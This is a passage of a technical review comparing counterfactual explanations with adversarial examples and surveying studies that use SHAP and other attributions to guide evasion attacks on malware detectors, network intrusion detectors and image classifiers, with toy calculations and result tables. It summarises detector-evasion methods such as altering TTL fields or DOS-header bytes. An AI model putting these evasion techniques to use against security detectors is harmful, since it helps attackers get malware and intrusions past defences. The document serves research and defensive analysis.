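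For a linear model, an exact L2 counterfactual determines the whole boundary. Here, the change is proportional to (1, 4, 5), which gives the orientation of the plane, and the counterfactual is a point on it. For a curved boundary, a counterfactual gives only local information, but Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, still found counterfactuals useful for copying models because they lie so close to the boundary.

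A single counterfactual can also leave out relevant features. The L1 counterfactual changes only x3, although lowering x2 by 0.25 would work nearly as well. Similarly, Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant to the decision. For this reason, they often prefer to give people several different counterfactuals.

### How closely explanation methods and attacks agree

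*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2017 counterfactual method with two gradient-based attacks. One of them, DeepFool, repeatedly takes the shortest step to where the boundary would be if the score were linear. When the score is linear, that step is −s(x) · w/‖w‖², the same change computed above.

The counterfactual method reaches the same point only in the limit. Putting the weight λ on the distance instead of on the penalty, and using squared L2 distance, the best change is

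(t − s(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

With λ = 1, the toy program moves by w/43 and still scores 1/43, so the detector still labels it malicious. The remaining score approaches 0 as λ does. Pawelczyk and colleagues claim the methods coincide at a particular nonzero λ, but their derivation drops a factor of 1/λ. This error doesn't affect the broader conclusion that both methods move an input toward the same point.

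They also compared two methods that search through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic inputs. One comes from work on explanations and the other from work on attacks. The two methods have identical objectives if they use the same generative model and allow every feature to change.

The experiments used data on incomes, bail decisions and credit. For each input, the researchers ranked the features by the changes an explanation method made to them, did the same for an attack, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For a neural network trained on the income data, the average rank correlation was 0.92 to 0.93 between the gradient-based methods and 0.98 between the two methods that used a generative model. Between a gradient-based method and one that used a generative model, it was 0.63 to 0.74. The rankings therefore depended more on how a method searched than on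 whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

The comparison by Pawelczyk and colleagues is good evidence that the algorithms are alike, but it left out one of the usual differences. To make the comparison fair, they let the explanation methods change every feature, whereas a real lender would normally rule out changes to an applicant's age. They also didn't test whether the new decisions were right.

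### Whether the new answer is wrong

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, thinks the shared formula has caused confusion. He defines a counterfactual to x as an input that is classified differently from x and is as close to x as possible. An adversarial example only has to be within a chosen distance ε of x, but the model must misclassify it.

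The argument for requiring adversarial examples to be misclassified uses an imaginary perfect classifier of handwritten digits. The nearest image to a 3 that it classifies differently might be a similar-looking 9. This 9 is a counterfactual, but it isn't an adversarial example because the classifier labels it correctly. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts can't be the same.

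This seems right, but the test is harder to apply to loans. In an example from Freiesleben, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The lie doesn't change her ability to repay, so if the bank was right to reject her, accepting her is a mistake. The altered application is adversarial, and also a counterfactual if no smaller change would have worked.

If the bank's original rejection was a mistake and she would have repaid, the same lie produces the correct decision. It then isn't adversarial under the definition, even though it exploits the same weak point. Freiesleben sketches an alternative definition that handles this case better, in which an adversarial example is a small change to causally irrelevant features that unjustly affects the prediction. Applying it requires some knowledge of what causes what, which is hard to get for loans and may not even make sense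 for individual pixels.

The applicant who needs 2,000 more in income could get a raise or type a higher number into the form. The model receives the same x′ either way, but her finances improve only if she gets the raise. No test of x′ alone can distinguish the two cases, so the bank has to check her payslips. Similarly, the program at (5.976, 0.405, −0.119) might be harmless if the change removed its malicious behaviour, but if it still does the same damage, the detector is wrong.

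There may also be no right answer to compare a model's output with. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that when institutions use a model's outputs to decide on loans or bail, there is no truth independent of the decision. That is somewhat too strong for loans, since a lender eventually learns whether the people it accepted repay, though it never learns whether those it rejected would have. Freiesleben restricts the term "adversarial" to inputs that have a true label, which keeps the definition consistent but leaves such cases undecided.

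The other difference in the definitions, closeness, is less important, as Freiesleben acknowledges. Closeness matters for explanations because a needlessly distant alternative can include irrelevant changes. If a bank showed a woman an accepted application from a man with a higher salary, she might conclude that her gender counted against her when only the salary mattered. An attacker can tolerate unnecessary changes, and may even prefer a more distant input because it is more likely to fool other models.

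### Plausible, achievable or hidden changes

Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial images fail as explanations because they lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so don't describe a possible world. Browne and Swift reply that manipulated images are part of the real world, and that some adversarial images still fool classifiers after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a cheap camera.

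*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, which resemble real members of the target class, from actionable ones, which respect limits on which features can change and how. Even an actionable change may not work in practice. Freiesleben points out that by the time someone has raised her salary, she may be five years older and the bank may be using a different model.

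These requirements are good for advice, but attacks can meet them too. A malware author needs a program that runs, and a fraudster needs an application that looks normal. The two extra pets are plausible and easy to claim. Conversely, a counterfactual can be impossible without being an attack, as with the student whose race is 0.3.

Plausibility helps explain why the same search tends to produce advice when run on tabular data and attacks when run on images. Freiesleben argues that training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and that images of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably in a region where the model has seen no data and its predictions are unreliable. Tabular data usually has fewer features with simpler relationships, so a small change more often leads to a sensible input.

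*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) also reports that standard gradient-based searches for image counterfactuals tend to produce adversarial examples. Its method instead runs something like an attack on a compressed representation of the image, to keep the search closer to realistic images.

A counterfactual explanation has to point out what changed, while an attacker usually wants to hide it. This difference doesn't always separate the two, since Browne and Swift cite attacks that alter a single, visible pixel and still fool the model without explaining much. They conclude that the difference is whether the features mean something to people, as income does and a pixel value doesn't. Freiesleben objects that attacks also exist on tables of meaningful features, including some that deliberately alter the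 features experts consider irrelevant.

None of these properties can be determined from the minimisation alone. To judge whether releasing a counterfactual exposes a weak point, a bank must consider whether an applicant could make the change, or fake it, without becoming a better credit risk. By this standard, the bank can fairly safely mention verified income but not the number of pets.

Researchers who study counterfactual explanations and those who study adversarial examples increasingly borrow each other's methods. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses attack strategies to find counterfactual explanations for neural networks that classify nodes in a graph. Conversely, Altmeyer and colleagues reuse unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples during training.

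### Sufficient sets and overturning sets

Explanations and changed decisions are also linked logically, in a way that doesn't depend on a measure of distance. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees a certain class for every input containing them, and a counterexample as a set that guarantees some other class. Both must be minimal, meaning that dropping any value would lose the guarantee.

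They prove that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise some input could match both, and the model would have to put it in two classes. In their example, a model predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. One explanation for "wait" is that the restaurant has some patrons and the estimated wait is at most an hour. One counterexample is that the number of patrons is not "some" and the prices are high, which contradicts the explanation on the number of patrons.

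Ignatiev and colleagues form an adversarial example by taking the counterexample closest to a given input and leaving the input's other features unchanged. They count any nearest input with a different prediction as adversarial, whether or not that prediction is correct, so their result is about counterfactuals in Freiesleben's terms.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove a version for a single input, which uses two kinds of minimal set:

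- A sufficient set is a group of features that guarantees the current decision if they keep their values, whatever happens to the rest.
- An overturning set is a group of features that can change the decision while all the others keep their values.

Every sufficient set must share a feature with every overturning set. Otherwise, someone could overturn the decision without changing the features that guarantee it, which is a contradiction. The sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every overturning set, and the same holds with the roles swapped. A complete list of either kind is therefore enough to work out the other.

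For the AND and OR rules at (1, 1), the lists are mirror images:

| Rule | Sufficient sets | Overturning sets | L0 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} | 1 |
| OR | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} | 2 |

The SHAP values were 0.5 and 0.5 for both rules, but these lists differ between them. The L0 distance is the size of the smallest overturning set. In the three-feature example from Huang and colleagues, which falls between the two rules, any two features form both an overturning set and a sufficient set.

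In the toy detector, if the features can take any value, each can overturn the decision alone, so the only sufficient set contains all three features, including x3 with its SHAP value of 0. If each feature can move by at most 0.3, lowering x1 by that much leaves the score at 0.7, so x1 can't overturn the decision alone, but x2 and x3 each still can. The overturning sets are then {x2} and {x3}, and the only sufficient set is {x2, x3}. Feature x1 is in none of these sets, despite having the largest SHAP value. This fits a general result in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) that a feature belongs to some sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some overturning set.

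A sufficient set gives a defender a guarantee. If nobody can tamper with x2 and x3, no permitted change to x1 will get this program past the detector. But the guarantee requires exact reasoning about the model, which can be impractical when there are many features.

In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues report a strong correlation between overturning sets and SHAP's explanations, which suggests that SHAP often picks out features that can change a decision. But a feature can belong to an overturning set even if it has to change enormously to alter the decision, so the correlation is weak evidence of which features offer the shortest way across the boundary.

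## Evasion attacks that use attributions to choose what to change

An attacker who can freely rewrite part of an input may accept any change that crosses the decision boundary, even a very large one, and a SHAP ranking could be good enough to find it. Several research groups have built evasion attacks on this idea, and most report high success rates. These rates alone don't show that the explanations helped, because many classifiers are easy to fool without them.

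### The usual procedure and the explanation gain

The attacks differ in their details, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Compute attributions for the input, or for a sample of similar inputs, and rank the features.
2. Discard the features that the attacker can't change.
3. Alter the remaining features in order of rank, keeping every value within its valid range.
4. Send each altered version to the classifier, and stop when the label changes.

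The toy program at (6, 0.5, 0) has SHAP values of 6, 2 and 0, so the attack begins with x1. Lowering x1 in steps of 0.5 takes the score from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, which the detector labels benign. The attack succeeds after two queries, but the total change of 1 is five times the change needed in x3. An attacker who wants to keep the change small would do better to change x3, but an attack that starts with the highest SHAP value stops before it tries x3.

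To find out what the explanations contribute, one has to run the attack without them. The explanation gain is

success rate with explanations − success rate without explanations,

where both attacks work on the same inputs, may make the same changes and may send the same number of queries. One can also measure the gain in queries saved or in the size of the change. It depends heavily on what replaces the explanations. An attack might do much better with SHAP than with randomly chosen features, and no better than with gradients.

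*Cutpurse* (2026), a paper on copying models, includes a control that most evasion studies lack. It replaced SHAP-ranked features with random ones and left the rest of the method unchanged. Compared with random features, the SHAP ranking changed the copies' agreement with the originals by an average of −0.16 percentage points over 30 combinations of model and dataset, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to 1.35. Individual results ranged from −11.2 to +9.8 points, so testing only one or two combinations could easily have shown a large gain or loss. These results are for copying, and the effect on evasion could differ.

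### One header field in a network flow

In *When Explanations Help Attackers* (2026), Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues attacked a neural network that detects malicious network traffic. The model reads six fields from each of the first ten packets in a connection, or flow, for a total of 60 numbers. The fields are the packet's length, direction, TCP window size, TCP flags, time since the previous packet, and time to live (TTL), the number of further hops the packet may make before a router discards it.

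The researchers computed SHAP values for 100 malicious flows and took the median for each of the 60 numbers. The TTL of the fourth packet ranked highest. They then took 100 other malicious flows and changed that TTL in whole-number steps towards its lowest and highest permitted values. The network labelled 94% of these flows benign at one or more steps. An attack that chose fields at random succeeded on 54%.

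The 40-point gap may not be due entirely to the explanations, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. The guided attack scored 94% on new flows, whereas the random attack's 54% was measured on the flows that SHAP had explained. More importantly, the guided attack could search a field's whole range, but the random attack got at most three tries per flow, each changing one field to one new value.

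The paper includes a heatmap of how often random changes to each of the 60 numbers succeeded, which can be used to estimate how much the limit on tries matters. The average success rate is about 24%, counting the fields with no successes as 0. If tries were independent, at least one of three would succeed on 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%, of the flows, which is close to the observed 54%. With ten tries, this would rise to about 94%. The estimate is rough because each rate rests on only a handful of tries and some flows are probably harder than others, but it suggests that SHAP mostly saved the attacker a few queries per flow on a detector that was already easy to fool.

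The same experiment also shows how well SHAP importance matched the fields' actual effect:

| Field | Share of SHAP importance, by type of attack | Highest success rate of random changes in any packet |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | over 40% | 100% |
| TCP window size | 23–28% | 100% |
| Direction | 11–27% | 0% |
| TCP flags | about 6% or less | 100% |
| Packet length | near 0 | 0% |
| Time since previous packet | near 0 | 0% |

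SHAP ranked the two most useful fields highest. But it ranked direction above the flags, even though changing direction never changed the label and changing the flags often did. This trained network is another example of the difference between importance and boundary distance.

The successful changes were also large. In the fourth packet, most benign flows had a TTL of 128 and no malicious flow did, but Mangiacapre and colleagues had to raise the TTL well beyond 128 before the label flipped. The study also does not compare its attack with a gradient-based one. The version of SHAP it used is designed for neural networks and works from their internals, so an attacker who can run it could normally compute gradients too.

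### The same attack with and without explanations

Two older papers come closer to measuring the gain directly. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) began with simple attacks on eight models. Six classified Windows programs as malware or harmless, using different kinds of measurements. A seventh used a deep network to detect malware, and the eighth recognized handwritten digits.

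The attacks on the malware detectors added features to a malicious program's record, such as a system call the program hadn't made, until the label flipped. The attack on the digit reader added random noise to the background of the image.

When Amich and Eshete explained the altered inputs with LIME or SHAP, about 36% of the changes supported the original, correct label, which suggests that they worked against the attack. They then reran the attacks, this time explaining each input first and changing only features that supported the correct label. The table gives each model's accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

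| Data | Model | Accuracy after unguided attack | Accuracy after guided attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program behaviour | Neural network | 6.1% | 0% | 6.1 |
| Program behaviour | Logistic regression | 21.8% | 0% | 21.8 |
| Program behaviour | Random forest | 18.6% | 0% | 18.6 |
| Program behaviour | Extra trees | 16.3% | 0% | 16.3 |
| Program behaviour | Decision tree | 7.8% | 1.4% | 6.4 |
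| Program file contents | Boosted trees | 56.1% | 27.2% | 28.9 |
| Program file contents | Deep network | 12.1% | 11.7% | 0.4 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 33.1% | 24.7% | 8.4 |

The average gain is 13.4 points. This comparison is better evidence than the one in the Napoli study, because the guided attack is the unguided attack with a filter on which features it may change. However, it doesn't count the queries that LIME and SHAP need as part of the guided attack.

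Amich and Eshete suggest that the attack succeeded almost every time on program behaviour because those features only record whether a behaviour occurred. The attacker needs to know only whether flipping a feature helps, not how far to move it, which SHAP values are a poor guide to.

The guided attack reduced the random forest's accuracy to 0, yet LIME still classed 51% of the attack's changes as counterproductive, which raises doubts about the explanations. Amich and Eshete note that LIME's linear approximation may be a poor fit for such models. If so, the estimate that 36% of the original changes were counterproductive is also uncertain, because it comes from the same tools.

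### What SHAP adds for an attacker with gradients

Later in 2021, the same two researchers turned the filter into an add-on for existing attacks, called *EG-Booster*. It starts from the altered image another attack produced. It restores pixels that SHAP identifies as already counting against the correct class, unless this would undo a successful evasion. If the attack has failed, EG-Booster then changes pixels that supported the correct class, by random amounts within the original limit on the size of the change.

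The SHAP add-on helped most when the original attack succeeded least often. On a digit-reading network, it raised the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 28% to 90%. For a version that takes many small gradient steps from a random starting point, the rate rose from 55% to 89%. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, the same two attacks already succeeded on 83% and 91% of images under the L∞ measure, and the add-on raised those rates to 87% and 92%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower search for the smallest change that works, succeeded on 99.22% of those photographs with or without the add-on.

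Even the large gains are hard to attribute to SHAP. The add-on keeps every successful attack and retries every failed one, so it can't lower the success rate, and any sensible retry would probably raise it. Amich and Eshete report no comparison with randomly chosen pixels. The add-on also roughly halved the number of pixels that the Carlini-Wagner attack changed in the colour photographs, but it checked each restored pixel against the model. Restoring pixels in random order with the same checks would presumably have reduced the number too.

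Mollard and colleagues built an image attack directly from SHAP values, for attackers with white-box access. The attack selects very bright or very dark pixels that have large SHAP values of either sign, then moves them towards the middle of the brightness range in proportion to the size of their SHAP values. In the paper's text, they recommend moving pixels that count against the class towards the extremes instead, but their formula doesn't do this. They compare the attack with the version of the fast gradient sign method that takes several smaller steps.

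| Images | Accuracy before attack | Errors caused by gradient attack | Errors caused by SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 99.5% | 52% | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 98% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 34% | 60% |
| Women's and men's faces | 97% | 69% | 98% |

The SHAP attack did better than the gradient attack on three of the four datasets. Mollard and colleagues adjusted the strength of both attacks until the changes looked about equally faint, which is the weakest part of the comparison. The gradient attack changes each pixel by at most ε, which was 0.2 on three datasets. With the starting settings the researchers suggest for the SHAP attack, every selected pixel changes by at least 0.1, and one whose SHAP value is ten standard deviations from zero would change by 0.5. The SHAP attack's changes could therefore be larger under L∞ but smaller under L0, and the paper doesn't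 report either distance.

The gradient method was the more effective attack on cats and dogs, even with an ε of 0.01, a twentieth of its strength on the other datasets. This also suggests that the results depend a lot on the images, the network and the chosen strength. A control that changes randomly chosen pixels would help too, because moving bright and dark pixels towards middle values lowers the contrast and might cause errors whichever pixels the attack selects.

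Mollard and colleagues plausibly suggest that the gradient attack fails because the signs of the slopes may be misleading where the model's output has levelled off. SHAP compares outputs across larger changes, so it can still detect a feature's influence there, which could give it an advantage over a simple gradient attack. But an attacker with white-box access can also switch to a stronger gradient attack, and the Carlini-Wagner results leave very little room for SHAP to improve on that. For such an attacker, the evidence supports using SHAP for little more than improving weak attacks or perhaps changing fewer features.

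### Attackers who see only labels

An outsider normally can't access a classifier's gradients, and some classifiers, such as decision trees, don't have useful ones. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack on tabular data for someone who sees only the predicted label. The attack repeatedly picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to the size of its SHAP value, and changes it, stopping when the label flips. It then locates the boundary with a binary search between the last input with the old label and the first with the new one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the new label holds.

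On the toy program, this attack would pick x1 three quarters of the time and x2 one quarter of the time. It would never pick x3, the feature closest to the boundary. The attack also measures the size of a change by weighting each feature by its SHAP value, so changing x3 would add nothing to the measured size.

The method succeeded on at least 95% of inputs within ten iterations for all eight models and five datasets. The main results don't include a run without SHAP. Kazoom and colleagues compare their success rates with rates of 32% to 86% from an earlier paper on credit-card approvals, but that paper attacked different models with a different method, so the gap can't be attributed to SHAP's explanations.

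Some of the successes also mean less than they seem to. One of the eight models was a language model that had not been trained on the task, and its accuracy before the attack was between 22% and 53%. The new label may also be correct for the altered row. The Balance-Scale dataset gives the weights on the two sides of a scale and their distances from the centre, and the model predicts which way the scale tips. If an attack adds weight on the right and the model switches its answer to "right", the model may be correct.

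Siqueira, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal but Lethal*, compared a SHAP-guided attack with HopSkipJump, an established attack that uses no explanations. The target was a detector of attacks on a medical network, which uses both network traffic and patients' vital signs. HopSkipJump needs only the detector's predicted labels. It starts from a large change that crosses the boundary, moves back to the boundary by binary search, estimates the boundary's orientation from small random steps, and uses this estimate to find a crossing closer to the original input.

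HopSkipJump got every malicious sample past the detector, for both types of malicious traffic in the data. The SHAP-guided attack, which changed a single feature, also reached 100% on traffic that altered data, by shifting the sender's data rate by a third of a standard deviation. It was less successful on spoofed traffic, where the paper reports a success rate of 93%, but its table of predictions shows 205 of 240 samples (85%) getting through. The detector had missed 66 of those 240 before any attack.

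The SHAP-guided attack succeeded no more often than HopSkipJump in this comparison, even though the SHAP-guided attacker had white-box access. Its advantage was that it changed fewer features, while HopSkipJump altered nearly all of them, each by a very small amount. An attacker who controls only one or two features might therefore prefer the SHAP-guided attack. But SHAP's ranking still needed checking, because for traffic that altered data, one of its top three features had no effect on detection even when Siqueira and colleagues shifted it by a full standard deviation.

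### What attributions cost in queries

Each query to a live detector can give an attacker away. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) makes this argument about network intrusion detectors and designs its attack to interact with the target as little as possible. By this standard, Kazoom and colleagues' attack is less efficient than it sounds. It succeeds within ten iterations, but that count leaves out the queries needed to compute the SHAP values.

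An attacker with only black-box access may need many more queries to compute the attributions than to carry out the attack. Suppose a flow has 60 numbers, as in the Napoli study, and the attacker estimates SHAP values by adding the features in random orders. With a single baseline, each order takes about 60 queries, so 100 orders take about 6,000. Setting each number in turn to its lowest and highest permitted value takes 120 queries and shows which of those changes flip the label. Testing ten values for each number would take 600 queries, a tenth as many as the SHAP estimate.

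An attacker can reduce the computation needed per input by reusing a ranking. Mangiacapre and colleagues applied a ranking from 100 flows to 100 others. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) ranked words using 100 news texts in *Precise Language Deception* and used the ranking to attack 6,840 more. They say that a brute-force search can produce up to 500 times as many candidates to test. However, their attack changed the label for only 2% to 8% of the new texts, and they didn't compare it with changing random words. Reuse alone is also not a reason to prefer SHAP, because an attacker could test every field directly on a few flows and reuse the most effective ones.

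SHAP has a clearer advantage when no single change works. For example, under the OR rule with ten suspicious features, removing one feature at a time never changes the result. If the detector also reads 50 irrelevant features, SHAP gives those a value of 0, so the attacker can tell which ten to remove. An attacker who thinks of it can get the same list with less work by starting from a harmless program and adding one feature at a time.

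If the classifier's owner publishes an attribution with every decision, the attacker gets the feature ranking without extra queries. An attacker can also train a copy of the classifier and explain the copy as often as needed, but the copy may rely on different features from the original.

### Why the attacks work despite the impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proved that SHAP can be no better than guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. The successful attacks are consistent with this result, mainly because they don't rely on the inference being right. The attacker uses attributions to choose which changes to try first, then queries the model to check whether they worked. A misleading attribution wastes some queries, but the attack fails only if the attacker runs out of queries or permitted changes.

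On the altered toy detector, a small decrease in x1 raises the score, so an attacker who relied on the SHAP values for the direction would first move x1 the wrong way. The sweep in the Napoli study tries both directions. Here it would find that raising x1 by 1 brings the score to 0, and that lowering x1 also works once the decrease reaches about 2.43. The attack succeeds on both detectors with the same attributions because the queries provide the information that the attributions lack.

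The size of the changes matters as well. The theorem concerns behaviour close to the input, but when an attacker can move features all the way to their baseline values, the effect is much closer to what SHAP measures. The match isn't perfect, since in the TTL result the label flipped only after the field had gone well past the usual benign value.

Finally, the theorem is about the worst model in a broad class, and the models in these studies may be far from the worst. The Napoli network seems to have had many fields that could change its prediction, so even a mediocre ranking would soon have reached one. A good ranking would help more against a classifier with very few such fields, but a misleading one would also do the most harm there. None of these studies tests that case with a random control and an equal number of queries.

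### Altered features and real connections

Most of these experiments change numbers in a table, but an attacker has to change a real object. Amich and Eshete explicitly leave this step out of their study, so they didn't build the altered programs. Their attacks only add features to a program's record, which makes it more plausible that a program altered to match would still run.

An attacker doesn't control every feature of network traffic. The flows in the Napoli study contain packets from both directions. In an ordinary TCP connection, the second packet is the server's reply, so the server sets its TTL and window size. Mangiacapre and colleagues report 100% success from changing either field in the second packet, but an attacker on the client side can't set those values directly. Their main attack is more realistic because it changes the fourth packet, which usually comes from the client.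 Even so, routers lower the TTL at every hop, so the value that reaches the detector also depends on the route.

Features can also depend on each other. The medical-network data have separate features for the sender's data rate, the receiver's data rate and the overall rate. Siqueira and colleagues changed only the sender's rate, but in a real connection this would normally change the overall rate too. The detector might respond differently when both rates change.

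Some researchers do alter the real object. Siqueira and colleagues describe a 2020 attack that used explanations to modify malware files without breaking them. *XAI-driven adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* uses explanations to pick the important features and then changes the traffic itself. A follow-up, *XAI-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2025), tested the method in a real network against several detectors. It reports high evasion rates, which Siqueira and colleagues put at 95.7% to 100%, with traffic that remained malicious. They also list the follow-up as having no comparison with a conventional attack, so it is unknown how much of its success came from the explanations.

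## Shortcuts: weak points shared by many inputs

In the attack by Mangiacapre and colleagues, changing one header field got 94% of malicious flows past the detector. Because the same change works on so many inputs, the field is a weak point of the whole detector. An attacker who knows about it can skip the explanation step for later inputs. Defenders can prevent many failures at once by repairing it.

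Other weak points are specific to one input. In the toy detector, lowering x3 by 0.2 gets the program at (6, 0.5, 0) past it, but only because that program scores 1. For a program that scores 20, x3 would have to fall by 4. One can measure a model-wide weak point by applying the same change to many inputs and counting how many it flips. Lowering x3 by 1 takes 5 points off every score, so it flips every malicious program that scores 5 or less, which could be 30% of malware, for example.

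Shortcuts are a common cause of model-wide weak points. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has no bearing on it, such as a watermark that appears mostly on photos of one animal. Accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accidental pattern. Researchers call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was relying on the questioners' facial expressions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

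### Combining attributions from many inputs

A single attribution can reveal a shortcut if someone looks at the right input. To search more systematically, researchers compute attributions for many inputs and combine them, usually by summing the values within each meaningful group of features and averaging over inputs. A shortcut should then appear as a large average for a group that is irrelevant to the task.

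A feature's apparent importance depends on how its attributions are combined across inputs. If a feature has an attribution of 6 for one input and −6 for another, the plain average is 0, but the average absolute value is 6. Either average can also hide a shortcut that only some inputs contain. Suppose a watermark adds 5 points to the score of a fifth of the photos in a class and nothing to the rest, while the animal's outline adds 2 points to every photo. The watermark averages 1 point and the outline 2, even though the watermark adds more than the outline in every photo that contains it.

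Images pose a further problem because the same object can be anywhere in the picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) gives the example of ship photos. The classifier might use the sails in one photo and the bow in another, but averaging the heatmaps of pixel attributions just highlights the centre of the image.

SpRAy groups similar heatmaps instead of averaging them. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and clusters them. The clustering algorithm produces a list of numbers (eigenvalues), and a large jump between neighbouring ones suggests that the heatmaps fall into clearly separate groups. A person then looks at a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

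### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method on an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photos. It recognised horses well by the standards of the time. But for some horse photos, the heatmap concentrated on the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

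SpRAy sorted the horse heatmaps into four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the remaining two, it used the tag, with upright photos in one group and wide photos in the other.

The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photos, which greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and pasted it onto a photo of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network trained for the same task, so the data did not make the shortcut unavoidable.

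The neural network had learned a different shortcut, using padding at the edges of images as evidence of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. They had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut, and found it only when SpRAy showed clearly separate groups among the aeroplane heatmaps. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

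### MalConv and the file header

MalConv is a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and estimates the probability that it is malware. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find which bytes a public version of MalConv relied on. This version reads the first megabyte of each file.

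The researchers considered using a file full of zeros as the baseline, but MalConv gave it a 20% probability of being malware. They chose an empty file instead, which produced no response. MalConv represents an empty file as a long run of a special padding value that can't occur in a real file.

MalConv converts each byte into eight numbers before processing it, so the method returned eight attributions per byte. Demetrio and colleagues averaged these into one signed number, then added up the numbers within each part of the file. A Windows program starts with several headers:

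- The DOS header is left over from an older operating system. Modern Windows reads only two values in it.
- The COFF and optional headers contain information that Windows needs to load and run the program.

The sections, including the one that holds the program's code, come after these. The code had a large total attribution, but the COFF and optional headers outweighed it. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data, which is hard to reconcile with the large total for code.

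Bytes in the DOS header also received attributions, some towards "malicious" and some towards "benign". This was suspicious because most of them have no effect on what the program does. Demetrio and colleagues tested whether these bytes affected MalConv's classifications by changing only the DOS header, leaving alone the two values that Windows reads. They used MalConv's gradients to choose the new bytes. Of 60 malware samples, 52 evaded detection.

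This is strong evidence of a model-wide weak point, though the attack needed white-box access and a separate search for each file. The attributions alone didn't identify the DOS header as the target, since the COFF and optional headers had the largest totals. The DOS header was attractive because an attacker can change most of it without breaking the program.

The attack may not have needed Integrated Gradients. A year earlier, in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) computed plain gradients for their own copy of MalConv and found that the gradients were much larger at the start of the file. They predicted that changes there would be more effective than their own attack, which appended as many as 10,000 bytes to the end. That attack still succeeded 60% of the time, while appending random bytes achieved very little.

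The success of added bytes also shows a limitation of the empty-file baseline. If a program is shorter than a megabyte, MalConv fills the remaining positions with padding, as in the baseline. These positions therefore get an attribution of 0, like x3 in the toy detector, however steep the slopes are. An analyst who looked only at the attributions would have no reason to suspect the end of the file.

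Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge that their attack wouldn't fool a human expert, because a defender can easily replace the DOS header with a normal one. Doing this before every scan would remove all of the attack's changes. But it wouldn't remove changes elsewhere in the file, and the researchers were already looking into the unused gaps that compilers leave between functions.

### Later results on byte-based detectors

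Several of the same researchers tested more attacks in *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020). All of them worked well against MalConv, but only those that moved part of the file's content to make room for new bytes worked well against BBDnn, another byte-based network. This is probably because MalConv keeps the 128 strongest signals regardless of where they are in the file, so changes almost anywhere can outweigh the real evidence, while BBDnn keeps some information about location. Training BBDnn on more than ten times as much data made little difference to its robustness.

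The finding about headers and code looks less clear-cut in newer work. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, applied Integrated Gradients to both networks on 210 malicious and 210 benign programs. They squared the attributions, so that positive and negative values couldn't cancel, and calculated each region's share of the total:

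| Network and type of program | Code | Unused space between sections | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDnn, benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDnn, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

Code gets about half of the total in every row. This makes it hard to argue that MalConv nearly ignores code, though it doesn't directly contradict the 2019 result, because squaring gives more weight to a few large values and the COFF and optional headers don't have their own column. The weight on unused space in benign programs is more worrying, but it might be different in a more varied sample, since all the benign programs came from the system folder of one Windows 11 installation.

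The DOS header's share of the attributions is also small, given that changes to this region had defeated MalConv in 52 of 60 cases. As with single inputs, a region's share is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can use it.

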